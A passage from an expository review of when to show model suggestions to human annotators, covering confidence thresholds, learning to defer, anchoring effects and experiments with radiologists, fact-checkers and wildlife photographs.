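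Geifman and El-Yaniv offer a more practical way to choose the threshold for a trained model. The user sets a maximum error rate and a small acceptable chance of exceeding it. The method then takes a fresh set of labelled items, sorts them by confidence and tries a threshold. It counts the mistakes above that threshold and calculates the highest true error rate that is still reasonably compatible with the count. If this upper bound is below the user's limit, the method tries a lower threshold. Otherwise, it tries a higher one. Each attempt adds a chance that a threshold will look safe by luck, so the method divides the acceptable chance of failure among the attempts.

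They tried it on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, using about 5,000 to set the threshold and another 5,000 to test it. The network was right on 93.5% of photographs when it had to answer all of them. With a limit of 1% errors and a one-in-a-thousand chance of exceeding it, the network answered 78.6% of the test photographs and got 0.92% of those wrong.

The guarantee doesn't require the confidence scores to be accurate as probabilities, because the method measures the error rate on labelled data. If the scores rank answers badly, the bound still holds but may be far from the limit the user wanted. New items have to come from the same source as the labelled ones, and the labelled set has to be fairly large. If a project checked 160 tweets on which the model was confident and found 8 wrong suggestions, the observed error rate would be 5%, but the 95% upper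 bound would be about 9%, even if the threshold had been fixed in advance.

The guarantee covers the model's errors, but the quality of an annotation project depends on the labels that people submit after seeing the model's output. The guarantee still limits the harm from over-reliance, because people can over-rely only on wrong suggestions. If at most 1% of the displayed suggestions are wrong, over-reliance can cause errors in at most 1% of the labels on those items.

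But annotators can also reject correct suggestions, as many did in *Bias in the Loop*. The guarantee doesn't cover the items without suggestions. In the batch, unaided annotators would mislabel 60 of the 200 uncertain items, no matter how carefully the project had chosen its threshold.

### When checking is quicker than labelling

Confident suggestions may also save time. Suppose an item takes *t* seconds to label from scratch and a suggestion takes *c* seconds to check. An annotator spends *c* seconds if they accept the suggestion and *c* + *t* seconds if they reject it. If *p* is now the chance of acceptance, the expected time with a suggestion is *c* + (1 − *p*)*t*, which is less than *t* whenever *p* is greater than *c*/*t*.

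Suppose *c* is 4 seconds, *t* is 10, and annotators accept every right suggestion and reject every wrong one, so that *p* equals the model's accuracy. Labelling the batch from scratch takes 10,000 seconds. Suggestions save 9.5 − 4 = 5.5 seconds on each confident item, or 4,400 seconds over the 800 items. They save 6 − 4 = 2 seconds on each uncertain item, or 400 seconds over the 200 items.

So the confident-only policy saves eleven times as much time as the uncertain-only policy. Showing every suggestion saves even more, because the model is right on 60% of the uncertain items, above the 40% break-even point. With these numbers, saving time is not a reason to hide any suggestions.

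That changes when checking takes almost as long as labelling. Most of the work in labelling a tweet is reading it, and choosing one of four labels takes only a moment. If *c* were 9 seconds, suggestions would save 400 seconds on the confident items and add 600 on the uncertain ones. Showing suggestions only on the confident items would then save time, though only 4% of the total.

Acceptance is also a flawed measure of efficiency because an annotator who accepts wrong suggestions as well as right ones has a higher *p*, which makes the policy appear to save more time. The German student who accepted nearly everything would have looked like the most efficient person in the study. A gate that learned *p* from such annotators would show them even more suggestions.

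### Checking boxes or drawing them

In *Learning Intelligent Dialogs for Bounding Box Annotation*, Konyushkova, Uijlings and colleagues (2017) built a system for drawing boxes around objects in photographs that suggests a box only when checking suggestions is expected to be faster than drawing by hand. If the object is a large cat in a simple picture, the model's first box is usually good, and the annotator only has to approve it. If the object is a small potted plant in a cluttered room, the annotator may have to reject several boxes, which takes longer than drawing one.

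The team took its estimate of 1.8 seconds to check a box from earlier studies. Drawing a box took 25.5 seconds with an ordinary interface and 7 seconds with a faster one. The gate shows a box if its chance of acceptance is above about 7% (1.8/25.5) with the ordinary interface, or above 26% (1.8/7) with the faster one. These thresholds are so low that the gate, although it selects by confidence, will often show boxes that are probably wrong.

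The model can propose several boxes for the same object. The gate shows them one at a time, from most to least likely to be accepted, and stops when the next one's chance of acceptance falls below the threshold. The annotator then draws the box. Konyushkova and colleagues prove that this minimises the expected time if the chances are known. In practice, they estimated the chances with a second model, using the first model's score, the size of the box, the type of object and a few other features.

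A box counted as acceptable if it overlapped sufficiently with the correct one, by at least 50% under a loose standard and 70% under a strict one. (The overlap is the area the two boxes share, divided by the total area they cover.) These are the average times per object, in seconds, for four of the six situations the team tried:

| Situation | Always draw | Check one box, then draw if necessary | Time-based gate |
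|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model, slow drawing, loose standard | 25.5 | 17.3 | 12.6 |
| Weak model, fast drawing, strict standard | 7.0 | 7.6 | 6.8 |
| Strong model, fast drawing, strict standard | 7.0 | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| Strong model, fast drawing, loose standard | 7.0 | 2.5 | 2.7 |

The gate was always faster than drawing every box. Compared with the best fixed routine, it was clearly faster in three of the six situations, about equal in two and slower in one. With a strong model, nearly all the time saved came from showing boxes at all, and choosing where to show them added little. The gate was more useful when the model improved during the project. Annotators mostly drew boxes early on, then checked more suggested ones as the model learned from the new boxes.

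The simulated annotators in these tests took 1.8 seconds per box, accepting every box that met the standard and rejecting every box that didn't. They couldn't get tired or be swayed by a slightly bad box, so the results show how much time a gate could save with perfectly careful people, but don't measure anchoring.

Annotators may also be able to fix a bad suggestion without starting again. In *Iterative Bounding Box Annotation for Object Detection* (2020), annotators correct the proposed boxes instead of accepting or rejecting them. This weakens the time argument for hiding uncertain suggestions. In the example with *c* at 4 and *t* at 10, if a correction takes 6 seconds, dealing with even a wrong suggestion takes no longer than labelling from scratch.

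People don't always work faster with help. The workers in Jain and colleagues' study slowed down partly because they had extra material to read, but a large group of radiologists also slowed down when the help was only a single number.

### Uncertain suggestions on photographs of wildlife

Two experiments show more directly what happens when people see a suggestion from a model that is uncertain. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* used photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. Often only the wind has set off the camera, so someone has to decide whether the photograph shows an animal. The researchers let a model decide on 99% of the photographs, and it was right 97.8% of the time. On the remaining 1%, it was right only 57.7% of the time.

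They then showed 80 of these difficult photographs to 198 people recruited online. Each person saw some with the model's prediction and some without. People were right 57.8% of the time when they saw the prediction and 60.2% when they didn't.

Comparing photographs shown with a prediction alone to those shown with no message shows why. Correct predictions raised accuracy by 5.1 percentage points, and wrong ones lowered it by 8.7. Without a prediction, people tended to be right where the model was right, so correct predictions had fewer errors to fix. Where the model was wrong, people were still right about half the time, so wrong predictions had more correct judgments to spoil.

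The researchers chose the 80 photographs so that the model was right on exactly half, which makes its predictions look somewhat worse than they would in normal use. If the model had been right on 57.7% of the photographs, as it was on difficult ones in general, the same gains and losses would have lowered accuracy by about 0.7 points instead of 1.8. The experiment therefore supports hiding uncertain suggestions, mostly because they didn't help and less because they did much harm.

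### Radiologists and a model's predictions

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test, in which 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients at Stanford's hospitals. They saw some X-rays with a model's predictions and some without, and sometimes also had the patient's clinical history. For each abnormality, they gave a probability that it was present and said whether the patient needed treatment or further tests. The researchers compared the answers with the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

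The main analysis covered two broad kinds of abnormality, one in the lungs and one in the area around the heart. The model gave a probability that each was present. A probability near 0 means the model is confident the abnormality is absent, one near 1 means it is confident the abnormality is present, and one in the middle means it is unsure.

The model was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. The radiologists did take the predictions into account, since their answers moved about 18% closer to the model's. Predictions below 0.2 brought radiologists closer to the specialists' opinion, but predictions in the middle range had the opposite effect and led to more wrong decisions.

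This pattern supports the confident-only policy. The researchers randomised which readings came with a prediction, so the harm in the middle range can't be due to those X-rays being harder to read. The results were the same under several other definitions of the right answer.

The evidence for showing confident positive predictions is much weaker. Few patients had a prediction above 0.8, so the experiment can't show whether those predictions helped. Performance improved between 0.6 and 0.8, but this could have been due to chance. The radiologists also saw predictions across the whole range, and they might respond differently if they saw only the confident ones.

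A prediction of 40% shows how uncertain the model is, so seeing it should at least not leave a careful radiologist worse off. Agarwal and colleagues used a statistical model of how people revise their beliefs to work out what went wrong. It treats a radiologist's final judgment as a weighted combination of her own reading and the machine's prediction. If she reasoned perfectly, each would have a weight of 1 once any overlap between them was removed. The estimated weights were 0.88 for her own reading and 0.26 for the prediction.

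Giving the prediction too little weight would make it less useful, but it wouldn't make people's judgments worse. The harm came from radiologists also treating the prediction as independent evidence, even though it was based on the same X-ray they had seen. Suppose a radiologist notices a faint shadow and puts the chance of an abnormality at 25%, or odds of 1 to 3. The model has detected the same shadow, and its prediction would double the odds for someone who hadn't seen the X-ray. If the prediction adds nothing new, she should stay at 25%, but counting it as new evidence at full weight would raise her odds to 2 to 3, or 40%. Radiologists in the experiment gave predictions too little weight, which made such shifts smaller, but the shifts could still go in the wrong direction.

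An annotator can make the same mistake whenever they and a model read the same text or look at the same picture. Displaying the model's confidence beside an uncertain suggestion may not be enough to prevent it, because someone who understands the number perfectly can still count the same evidence twice.

Other results are less favourable to the confident-only policy. The predictions helped radiologists who were unsure of their own reading but harmed the performance of those who were sure that nothing was wrong. A policy based only on the model's confidence can't distinguish between these two groups. Where the model was confident that an abnormality was absent, it did better alone than the radiologists did with its help. The predictions also made readings about 4% slower, adding roughly seven seconds to a reading of nearly three minutes. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should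 go either to the model alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its prediction.

The predictions came from CheXpert, a 2019 model. A newer model might be confident more often, which would reduce the number of uncertain predictions but not the tendency to double-count them.

### Mistakes that the model is confident about

Under the confident-only policy, annotators see the mistakes they are probably least likely to catch. In the batch, 19 of every 20 suggestions on confident items are right, so annotators have little reason to stay alert. If they know how the gate works, they also know that the model is confident whenever a suggestion appears. And they don't see the uncertain suggestions that might have reminded them it can be wrong.

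There is little direct evidence on this. The invented errors in *Bias in the Loop* had no confidence scores, and Shi and colleagues didn't separate Sonnet's confident mistakes from its uncertain ones. The radiology experiment had too few high predictions to help.

Supporters can reply that such mistakes are rare if the confidence scores are sound. In the batch, wrong suggestions on the confident items could change only about 37 correct judgments to incorrect ones. Even if all 37 changed, the policy would still improve accuracy if right suggestions corrected more than 37 of the 61 errors they could correct, or about 60%. Someone who accepts every wrong suggestion will probably accept most of the right ones too.

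The balance between errors corrected and errors introduced can be even better with weaker annotators. On the sentences where Jain and colleagues' model was confident, it was about ten points more accurate than the crowd workers' majority. If the model's errors were unrelated to the majority's, right suggestions could correct about 270 of the majority's errors on those sentences, while wrong ones could spoil only about 100 of its correct answers.

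The reply is less convincing when annotators are very good. A project could raise its threshold to 0.99 and show only 4 wrong suggestions on 400 items. But if annotators would get 99% of those items right anyway, the suggestions could correct only 4 errors. The safest suggestions may be the ones people need least, which leaves saving time as the main reason to show them.

The reply also fails if the confidence scores are inflated, because many more mistakes will then pass the threshold. Even if the scores are accurate, a few mistakes can distort a dataset if they all favor the same label. Suppose the model is confident that every tweet containing the word "measures" is a Comment, as it suggested for the tweet about Naomi Campbell. If annotators accept 40 such mistakes, the dataset will have 40 too many Comments and 40 too few Unrelated tweets. Forty random errors would do less harm to a researcher's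 count of opinions, because they would partly cancel out. Both cases could have the same overall error rate of 5%, so a project that uses this policy also has to check the confident suggestions label by label.

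## The case for giving each item to the model or to an unaided annotator

If suggestions anchor people, a project can prevent over-reliance by not showing any. The assignment policy instead gives each item to the model or to an unaided annotator, whichever is likely to label it better.

In the batch of 1,000 items, the model would label the 800 confident items and get 760 right, and annotators would label the 200 uncertain ones and get 140 right. That makes 900 correct labels, compared with 876 from annotators alone, 880 from the model alone, and 888 from the confident-only policy with *g* and *d* both at 0.5. At 10 seconds an item, annotators would spend 2,000 seconds on the batch, compared with 5,600 under the confident-only policy.

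The drawback is that the model's 40 errors on the confident items enter the dataset unreviewed. If they all favour one label, no annotator can notice. A project could ask annotators to label a random sample of the confident items as a check. A sample of 80 would contain about four of the errors, enough to estimate the error rate roughly but probably too few to reveal a pattern.

Annotators who saw suggestions on items where the model was confident could do better than the model alone, but only if they could tell right suggestions from wrong ones. Suppose that, where the suggestion was right, it corrected 90% of the errors annotators would have made unaided. Where it was wrong, it would then have to spoil less than about 83% of the judgments they would have got right unaided. If right suggestions corrected only half of the errors, the limit would be about 17%. Jain and colleagues' crowd workers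 did not manage this. Even with the model's help, they did worse than the model alone on sentences where it was confident.

In the wildlife study, *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, the researchers estimated that if the model passed only 1% of photographs to people, they would have to look at about 1,000 a month instead of 109,000, which would take 3 hours instead of 302. The larger figure allows ten seconds for every photograph, but the researchers also say that an easy one takes about a second. If the easy photographs took a second each, the full set would take roughly 33 hours, and assignment would still remove nine-tenths of the work.

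### Learning to defer

A threshold on the model's confidence ignores how good the annotators are. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, give the example of a model that is bad at detecting melanomas without pigment. The threshold would pass those cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at detecting them, the patient is better off with the model's uncertain answer.

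Their alternative is *learning to defer*, which means training a system to decide which items go to a person, using data on the person's accuracy as well as the model's. Let *s* be 1 if an item goes to the person and 0 if the model labels it. The system's loss on that item is

(1 − *s*) × (the model's loss) + *s* × (the person's loss).

The training objective is to minimize the total over all items. Chow's rule is the special case in which the second loss is the same for every item. That would be reasonable if people were equally likely to make a mistake on any item, but they rarely are.

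Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, worked out the best rule for choosing between the model and the annotator when every mistake counts the same. For an item *x*, let *p*(*x*) be the probability of the most likely label and *q*(*x*) the probability that the annotator is right. The chance of an error is 1 − *p*(*x*) if the model labels the item and 1 − *q*(*x*) if the annotator does, so the item should go to the annotator whenever *q*(*x*) is at least as large as *p*(*x*). This can happen even with a perfect model of the available data, because the annotator may have information that the model lacks.

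The rule can also account for the annotator's time. If the annotator's time on an item counts as a fraction *k* of a mistake, the item should go to them only if *q*(*x*) − *k* is at least *p*(*x*). On the uncertain items in the batch, *q* is 0.7 and *p* is 0.6, so if *k* is above 0.1, the model should label everything.

A confidence threshold can send annotators items that the model would label more accurately. Suppose the 200 uncertain items are of two kinds, and the model is right on 60% of each. Annotators get 120 of 150 right on the first kind but only 20 of 50 on the second, perhaps because those tweets are full of slang. A threshold sends all 200 items to annotators. The optimal rule leaves the second kind to the model, which gets 30 right instead of 20. This raises the number of correct labels in the batch from 900 to 910 and gives annotators 50 fewer items to label.

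The same kind of rule might have found more of the 85 questions that Xu and colleagues' participants got right and GPT-5-mini got wrong. But learning *q* requires items that have both the right label and an annotator's own answer. Madras and colleagues suggest pooling decisions from many people, since people tend to make similar mistakes. That makes the data easier to collect, but the rule then fits a typical annotator and may fit a particular one badly.

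### Training the system

Researchers train such a system by minimising a *surrogate loss*, a smoother quantity that stands in for the number of errors on the training items. The error count itself is hard to minimise because training normally proceeds by small improvements, and a small change to the system's settings usually either changes no decision, leaving the count the same, or flips one and makes the count jump. A surrogate is *consistent* if minimising it leads to the same decisions as the optimal rule, given enough data and a flexible enough model.

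Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate treats "give this to the annotator" as an extra label. For the German tweets, the system would score five options, namely the four labels and deferral. A standard function called softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. The loss on a training item is then

−log(share of the right label) − *m* × log(share of deferral),

where *m* is 1 if the annotator labelled the item correctly and 0 if not. When the annotator was wrong, only the first term counts, and the system learns the right label as an ordinary classifier would. When the annotator was right, training pushes up both shares, which compete because the total is fixed.

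At the minimum, each label's share is its probability divided by 1 + *q*(*x*), and the share of deferral is *q*(*x*) divided by the same number. Suppose a tweet's most likely label has a probability of 0.6 and the annotator has a 0.7 chance of being right. The shares are 0.6/1.7, or about 0.35, and 0.7/1.7, or about 0.41, so the tweet goes to the annotator. Dividing both numbers by 1.7 doesn't change which is larger, so the shares lead to the same decision as the optimal rule.

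A project could instead train an ordinary classifier, train a second model to predict when the annotator will be right, and compare the two estimates. In theory, this also leads to the optimal rule. Mozannar and Sontag object that the classifier can't specialise. In their example, the classifier can only separate labels with a straight line, and the annotator is perfect on the more common of two kinds of item. A classifier that has to fit both kinds does poorly on each. Training it together with the deferral rule lets it fit just the less common kind, because the annotator can handle the rest. Projects that use a finished language model usually can't retrain it in this way, so comparing two separate estimates is more practical for them.

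The guarantee of consistency also assumes that the model can represent any rule. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) points out that when the model is more limited, minimising this loss or its extensions to several experts may fail to find a rule that makes no errors, even if the model can represent one.

### Estimating the annotator's accuracy

A system can choose correctly between model and annotator and still estimate poorly how often the annotator is right. Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, found this problem in Mozannar and Sontag's method, which recovers *q* by dividing the share of deferral by 1 minus that share. In the tweet example, 0.41/0.59 gives 0.7. A perfect annotator should produce a share of one-half, but training does not stop the share from going higher. When it does, the estimated chance that the annotator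 is right exceeds 100%.

In a simulation with the CIFAR-10 photographs, the simulated expert was right 75% of the time on five of the ten categories and 20% of the time on the others. The system put the expert's chance of being right above 100% on 39.4% of the test photographs. Verma and Nalisnick capped these values at 100%, but the estimates still differed from the expert's real accuracy by 7.58 percentage points on average.

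Their solution replaces the shares with a separate yes-or-no prediction for each option. This gives the annotator's accuracy its own estimate, which always lies between 0 and 1. The average gap fell to 3.01 points, and the system's decisions were about as accurate as before, or better, in tests that included hate speech and skin lesions. The new loss is also consistent. Its drawback is that the label probabilities no longer have to add up to 1.

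Better estimates matter whenever a project does more than compare *q* with *p*. If it subtracts a cost for the annotator's time, it will send people too many items when *q* is inflated. An inflated *q* also makes annotators' labels look more reliable than they are.

*Conformal prediction* avoids this training. It uses labelled items to build a list of plausible labels for each new item, and the list contains the right label at a chosen rate, such as 95% of the time. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) accepts the model's label if the list contains only one. Otherwise it passes the item to a suitable person, using records of which labels each person tends to confuse. If the list for a tweet were Comment and Unrelated, for example, a suitable person would be someone who rarely confuses those two. This makes good use of differences between annotators, but the decision to hand over an item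 still depends only on the model's uncertainty. The melanomas without pigment would go to a doctor even if every available doctor were worse at detecting them than the model.

### When the annotator's accuracy isn't fixed

These methods determine who decides each item, but not whether a person who gets one should see the model's suggestion, because they treat human accuracy as something the system can measure but not change. Madras and colleagues describe the human decision-maker as a "fixed, unknown black-box". Jain and colleagues criticise the standard approach for treating human accuracy this way.

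A message can change people's accuracy even when it tells them nothing about the answer. In the wildlife experiment, people were right on 58.4% of the difficult photographs when they saw no message, and on 61.9% when they were told only that the model had deferred. A system that had learned *q* from the first group would underestimate the second group's accuracy. The 3.5-point difference won't matter for most items, but it could change the decision where *p* and *q* are close.

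Banerjee, Teso and Passerini (2023), in *Learning to Guide Human Experts via Personalized Large Language Models*, argue that under learning to defer, experts may rely too heavily on the machine's decisions, and that they get no help with the cases it passes to them. Under strict assignment, annotators never see the model's labels, so they can't over-rely on them, but they still get no help with the items that were hardest for the model. Banerjee and colleagues propose that the machine write guidance for every case and leave every decision to the human. Their system uses a small amount of human feedback to teach a language model to write this guidance, and they describe its results on a medical diagnosis task as preliminary.

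*Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare* (2024) also divides cases between the model and a clinician, but adds guidance only to those the clinician decides. It calls this *guided deferral* and tested it in a pilot study with language models small enough to run on modest computers, which helps hospitals that can't send patient data elsewhere.

For annotation, guided deferral is a compromise between the assignment policy and the uncertain-only policy. It can bring anchoring back if the guidance reveals the model's answer. Jain and colleagues' best combination was a form of guided deferral that used quotations as guidance, but the quotations made no measurable difference once people had more practice.

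### A direct test with fact-checkers

The radiology study also favoured assignment. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), which shares two authors with that study, tested assignment on fact-checking. People recruited online judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. They could search the web and earned 35 cents for each right answer, with a chance of a further $20. The predictions came from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, which had no web access, and each was a calibrated probability that the statement was true.

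In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each and saw the model's prediction every time. They were right on 73.5% of the statements, almost the same as the model's 73.3%. But when the prediction was 50%, people were right 62% of the time, which is better than guessing. When it was below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better to follow the model.

People also put in less effort when the model was confident. They spent about 40% less time on a statement with a prediction of 100% than on one with a prediction of 50%. Part of this gap is probably because the statements were easier, since people working without predictions were also slightly more accurate where the model was confident. In the second stage, the team randomly varied whether people saw predictions, which allowed a cleaner comparison. People without predictions averaged about 48 seconds per statement. Seeing a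 prediction saved about 7 seconds when it was above 75%, 4 seconds when it was below 25%, and 1 second in between.

This loss of effort did little harm. The team estimated how accurate people's own judgments would have been before they took the prediction into account. Overall, these judgments were hardly worse when people saw predictions, though they were 2.7 percentage points less accurate on statements that the model rated as probably false. Overconfidence was a bigger problem. When people reported being certain that a statement was true, it was false 16% of the time. The team's statistical model suggests that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while giving the model's predictions their proper weight would add only 0.1. The radiologists, by contrast, gave the predictions far too little weight.

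The team used the first-stage results to design policies for the second, and registered them in advance in *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration* (2024). The second stage had 2,000 new participants, who each judged eight statements under each of five policies. These are the results for four of them, with statements that the model labelled alone counted as taking no time:

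| Policy | Accuracy | Average seconds of human work |
|---|---|---|
| People label everything without predictions | 68.9% | 48 |
| People label everything with predictions | 72.3% | 45 |
| Model labels confident statements, people label the rest without predictions | 74.7% | 16 |
| Model labels confident statements, people label the rest with predictions | 74.9% | 20 |

The third policy is the assignment policy, except that people saw the same figure, 57%, beside every statement they received. This was the average for the whole group, so it gave no information about any particular statement.

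Once the model had labelled the statements it was confident about, showing its predictions on the others added only 0.2 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.44). The version with predictions took more time, at least partly because it sent people a wider range of statements. Agarwal and colleagues also checked how much accuracy a more elaborate system might gain, using a statistical rule that combined people's own probabilities with the model's. It reached 75.3%, so assignment was already close to the best this group and this model could do together.

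The result supports assignment less if a person has to label every item. In that case, showing predictions raised accuracy by about three and a half points. Most of that gain probably came from the confident statements, since predictions added so little on the uncertain ones. This favours showing predictions only on confident items over showing them only on uncertain ones, though the team tested neither policy.

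### When the model is much better

GPT-4o was a leading model when the experiment took place in 2024. The team also calculated what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from 2026, on a random sample of 5,000 of the statements. With web access, Sol alone was right on 86.4% of them. The best policy would still send people 13.9% of the statements, compared with 45.5% for GPT-4o, but this would raise accuracy by only 0.4 points over Sol alone. With GPT-4o, the gain on the same sample was 2.3 points.

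These predictions assume that people would respond to Sol's probabilities as the participants in 2024 responded to GPT-4o's. If the predictions are roughly right, a project with a similar task would pay annotators to label one statement in seven and gain 20 correct labels in 5,000. The team also checked 20 of Sol's apparent errors by hand and found that 12 came from wrong or ambiguous reference labels, so a gain that small would be hard to verify.

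## The case for showing suggestions where they are expected to improve the label

Some projects need a person's label on every item, so they can't use the assignment policy. They still have to decide which suggestions to show. The benefit gate shows a suggestion only if the project expects it to improve the final label.

The argument for this gate is that confidence measures how hard an item is for the model, but whether a suggestion helps also depends on how likely the annotator is to be right without it and on what she does when she disagrees with it. The two confidence policies don't take these factors into account, so they work only where the factors happen to correlate with the model's confidence.

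### When a suggestion helps

Take a group of items and assume that the model and the annotator make their errors independently. On a share *a*(1 − *h*) of the items, the suggestion is right and the annotator alone would be wrong. Suggestions repair a fraction *g* of these errors. On a share (1 − *a*)*h*, the suggestion is wrong and the annotator alone would be right, and suggestions spoil a fraction *d* of these judgments. Showing the suggestions therefore changes accuracy by

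*a*(1 − *h*)*g* − (1 − *a*)*hd*.

This is above zero when

*a*/(1 − *a*) > (*d*/*g*) × *h*/(1 − *h*).

The left side is the model's odds of being right, and *h*/(1 − *h*) is the annotator's. If annotators follow wrong suggestions as readily as right ones, *g* equals *d* and the condition becomes *a* > *h*, so suggestions help wherever the model is more accurate than the annotator.

Suppose *g* and *d* are both 0.4. The table shows the results for the batch of 1,000 items, first with the original annotators and then with a different group who are excellent on the confident items but poor on the uncertain ones.

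| | 800 confident items | 200 uncertain items |
|---|---|---|
| Model's accuracy, *a* | 95% | 60% |
| Original annotators' accuracy, *h* | 92% | 70% |
| Change in correct labels | +9.6 | −8 |
| Other annotators' accuracy, *h* | 99% | 40% |
| Change in correct labels | −12.8 | +16 |

The confident-only policy gains 9.6 correct labels with the original annotators but loses 12.8 with the others. The uncertain-only policy loses 8 with the original annotators and gains 16 with the others. The model and its confidence scores are the same in both cases, so a project could not choose between the policies from those scores alone.

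In practice, *g* and *d* are rarely equal. When Jain and colleagues' fact-checkers saw evidence, reasoning and a verdict on uncertain sentences, the net *g* was about 0.5 and the net *d* about 0.27. The model was less accurate than the workers on these sentences, but they made a small, statistically non-significant gain with its help. A gate that showed suggestions only where *a* was greater than *h* would have withheld that help.

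In the same study, right suggestions raised the workers' accuracy by 14.7 points and wrong ones lowered it by 16.5, so such suggestions improve accuracy overall if the model is right on more than 16.5/(14.7 + 16.5), or about 53%, of the items. For the difficult wildlife photographs, the same calculation gives a threshold of 63%, but the model was right on only 57.7% of them.

Shared errors also change the calculation. Suppose the model and the original annotator are both wrong on 44 of the 200 uncertain items, instead of the 24 that independence implies. Suggestions could then repair 16 errors and spoil 36 correct judgments. The difference is still 20, so with equal *g* and *d* the loss is still 8 labels. But annotators now have to be better at telling good suggestions from bad ones, because *g* has to be 2.25 times *d* to break even, up from 1.6 times. On the confident items, where the model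 is more accurate than the annotator, shared errors make it easier for suggestions to help.

### Estimating the value of a suggestion

A project could estimate *a*, *h*, *g* and *d* for each group of items, but it can also measure the effect of showing suggestions directly. Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I Stay or Should I Show?*, developed a method for doing this item by item. They write *r*₀(*x*) for the chance that a typical person mislabels item *x* without the suggestion, and *r*₁(*x*) for the chance with it. The *value of information* is the difference:

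VoI(*x*) = *r*₀(*x*) − *r*₁(*x*).

If people mislabel 30% of tweets like this one on their own and 34% with a suggestion, the value of showing the suggestion is −0.04, so it should stay hidden.

The method also lets a project set a budget, *B*, which is the largest share of items on which it will show a suggestion. The team proves that the best gate shows suggestions on the items with the highest value and stops when the budget runs out or the value falls to zero. This follows because the expected number of errors is the number people would make unaided minus the total value of the suggestions they see, so choosing the largest positive values within the budget minimizes expected errors.

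A gate that shows suggestions only where they are expected to improve the label can show fewer than its limit allows. A project that instead shows suggestions on its most uncertain 30% of items will do so even when every suggestion makes the label worse.

A person either sees the suggestion or doesn't, so the method compares different people to estimate the risk of a mistake with and without it. Each item needs a known right answer, a label from someone who saw the suggestion, and a label from someone who didn't. One model learns to predict the mistakes people make without suggestions, another learns to predict the mistakes they make with them, and the gate subtracts one prediction from the other.

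For this comparison to be fair, chance should decide which items appear with a suggestion, at least among items that look alike. Every kind of item has to appear both with and without a suggestion, and the people who see suggestions have to come from the same population as those who don't. A project can arrange all of this by randomising, but it is harder to guarantee that a person's label depends only on what they see on that item. If earlier suggestions change how people judge later items, the estimates mix that effect with the effect of the suggestion on the current item.

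The team's preferred estimator, ClassWise, treats each label separately because people confuse some labels more than others. Suppose a tweet has a 60% chance of being a Comment and a 40% chance of being Unrelated. Without suggestions, annotators miss 10% of Comments and 40% of Unrelated tweets, so their risk of mislabelling this tweet is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.22. With suggestions, they miss only 5% of Comments but 60% of Unrelated tweets, so the risk rises to 0.27 even though they are better at recognising the likelier label.

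These estimates will contain errors, and the team proves limits on how much those errors can reduce accuracy. Compared with hiding every suggestion, the gate can raise the error rate by at most the typical size of the estimation error (its root mean square) multiplied by the square root of the share of items shown. The limit is smaller for a gate that shows suggestions only when the estimated benefit is clear. If the typical error is 5 percentage points and the gate shows suggestions on a quarter of the items, accuracy can be at most 2.5 points lower than with no suggestions. If the best possible gate would also show a quarter, the learned gate can be at most about 3.5 points less accurate than it.

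A project can't calculate these limits from its own data, because it never observes the true values and so doesn't know how far off its estimates are. But the limits imply that a gate that rarely shows suggestions can't do much damage.

### Fraudulent emails and noisy photographs

Giacchetta and colleagues tried the method on 1,000 real emails, some legitimate and some fraudulent. In an earlier experiment, 300 people had judged 20 emails each, and a randomly chosen part of the group had also seen a model's prediction. On the 200 test emails, showing people every prediction lowered their average accuracy from about 0.79 to 0.76, compared with showing them none.

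The learned gate reached an accuracy of about 0.81 with a budget of 30%. With larger budgets, it began to show predictions that it had wrongly scored as helpful, and accuracy fell to slightly below 0.79. A gate that showed predictions on the most uncertain emails never did better than hiding all predictions, and its accuracy fell steadily as its budget grew.

The gain from 0.79 to 0.81 is uncertain because it amounts to only about four labels on 200 emails. The team trained each gate five times but always tested it on the same emails, so the reported margins of error don't account for chance in which emails were chosen. The uncertainty scores also came from a classifier that the team built for the gate, not from the model whose predictions people saw, so the comparison is a close but inexact test of the uncertain-only policy.

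The choice of estimator also mattered. A simpler one, which fit a single model to data from both conditions, predicted a benefit on almost every email. With that estimator, the gate showed nearly every suggestion at high budgets and lost its advantage.

The second dataset had 1,200 photographs, overlaid with heavy visual noise, which people sorted into 16 categories. The help was a short list of plausible categories, and showing it on every photograph raised accuracy from about 0.77 to 0.85. The learned gate did slightly better than that with a budget of 70%, and did best, at about 0.86, with a budget of 90%. A gate based on uncertainty came much closer to the learned gate than it had on the emails, and matched it once both showed help on at least 80% of the photographs. A gate that can't detect harmful help loses little accuracy when help is useful on almost every item.

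People worked with lists in one study and without them in another, so some of the difference could be due to who took part. But the two groups seem to have been similarly accurate without help. Some people saw a list of all 16 categories, which gave them no information, and they were right 77.1% of the time, compared with 76.5% for people without lists on the same photographs.

The team then tested the learned gate on 545 new participants, of whom 272 classified 20 emails each and 273 classified 20 photographs each. In half the conditions, the gate controlled when help appeared. In the others, people asked for help themselves, up to a limit of 6 or 14 items. The five most accurate participants won £5 each, and among people who asked for help, ties went to those who had asked less.

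On the photographs, people were right 80% of the time when the gate determined whether they saw a prediction and 77% when they decided for themselves (*p* = .025). On the emails, the figures were 82% and 83%, which did not differ significantly. People followed the email predictions 96% of the time when they had asked for them but only 85% when the gate had shown them unasked, perhaps because people accept advice more readily when they have requested it.

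The team also calculated that accuracy on the emails would have risen from 82% to 85% (*p* = .004) if the model's answer had replaced the person's wherever the gate showed it. This is the assignment policy with the learned gate in place of a confidence threshold. If a project allows the model to label some items alone, the items a benefit gate picks out may be good candidates.

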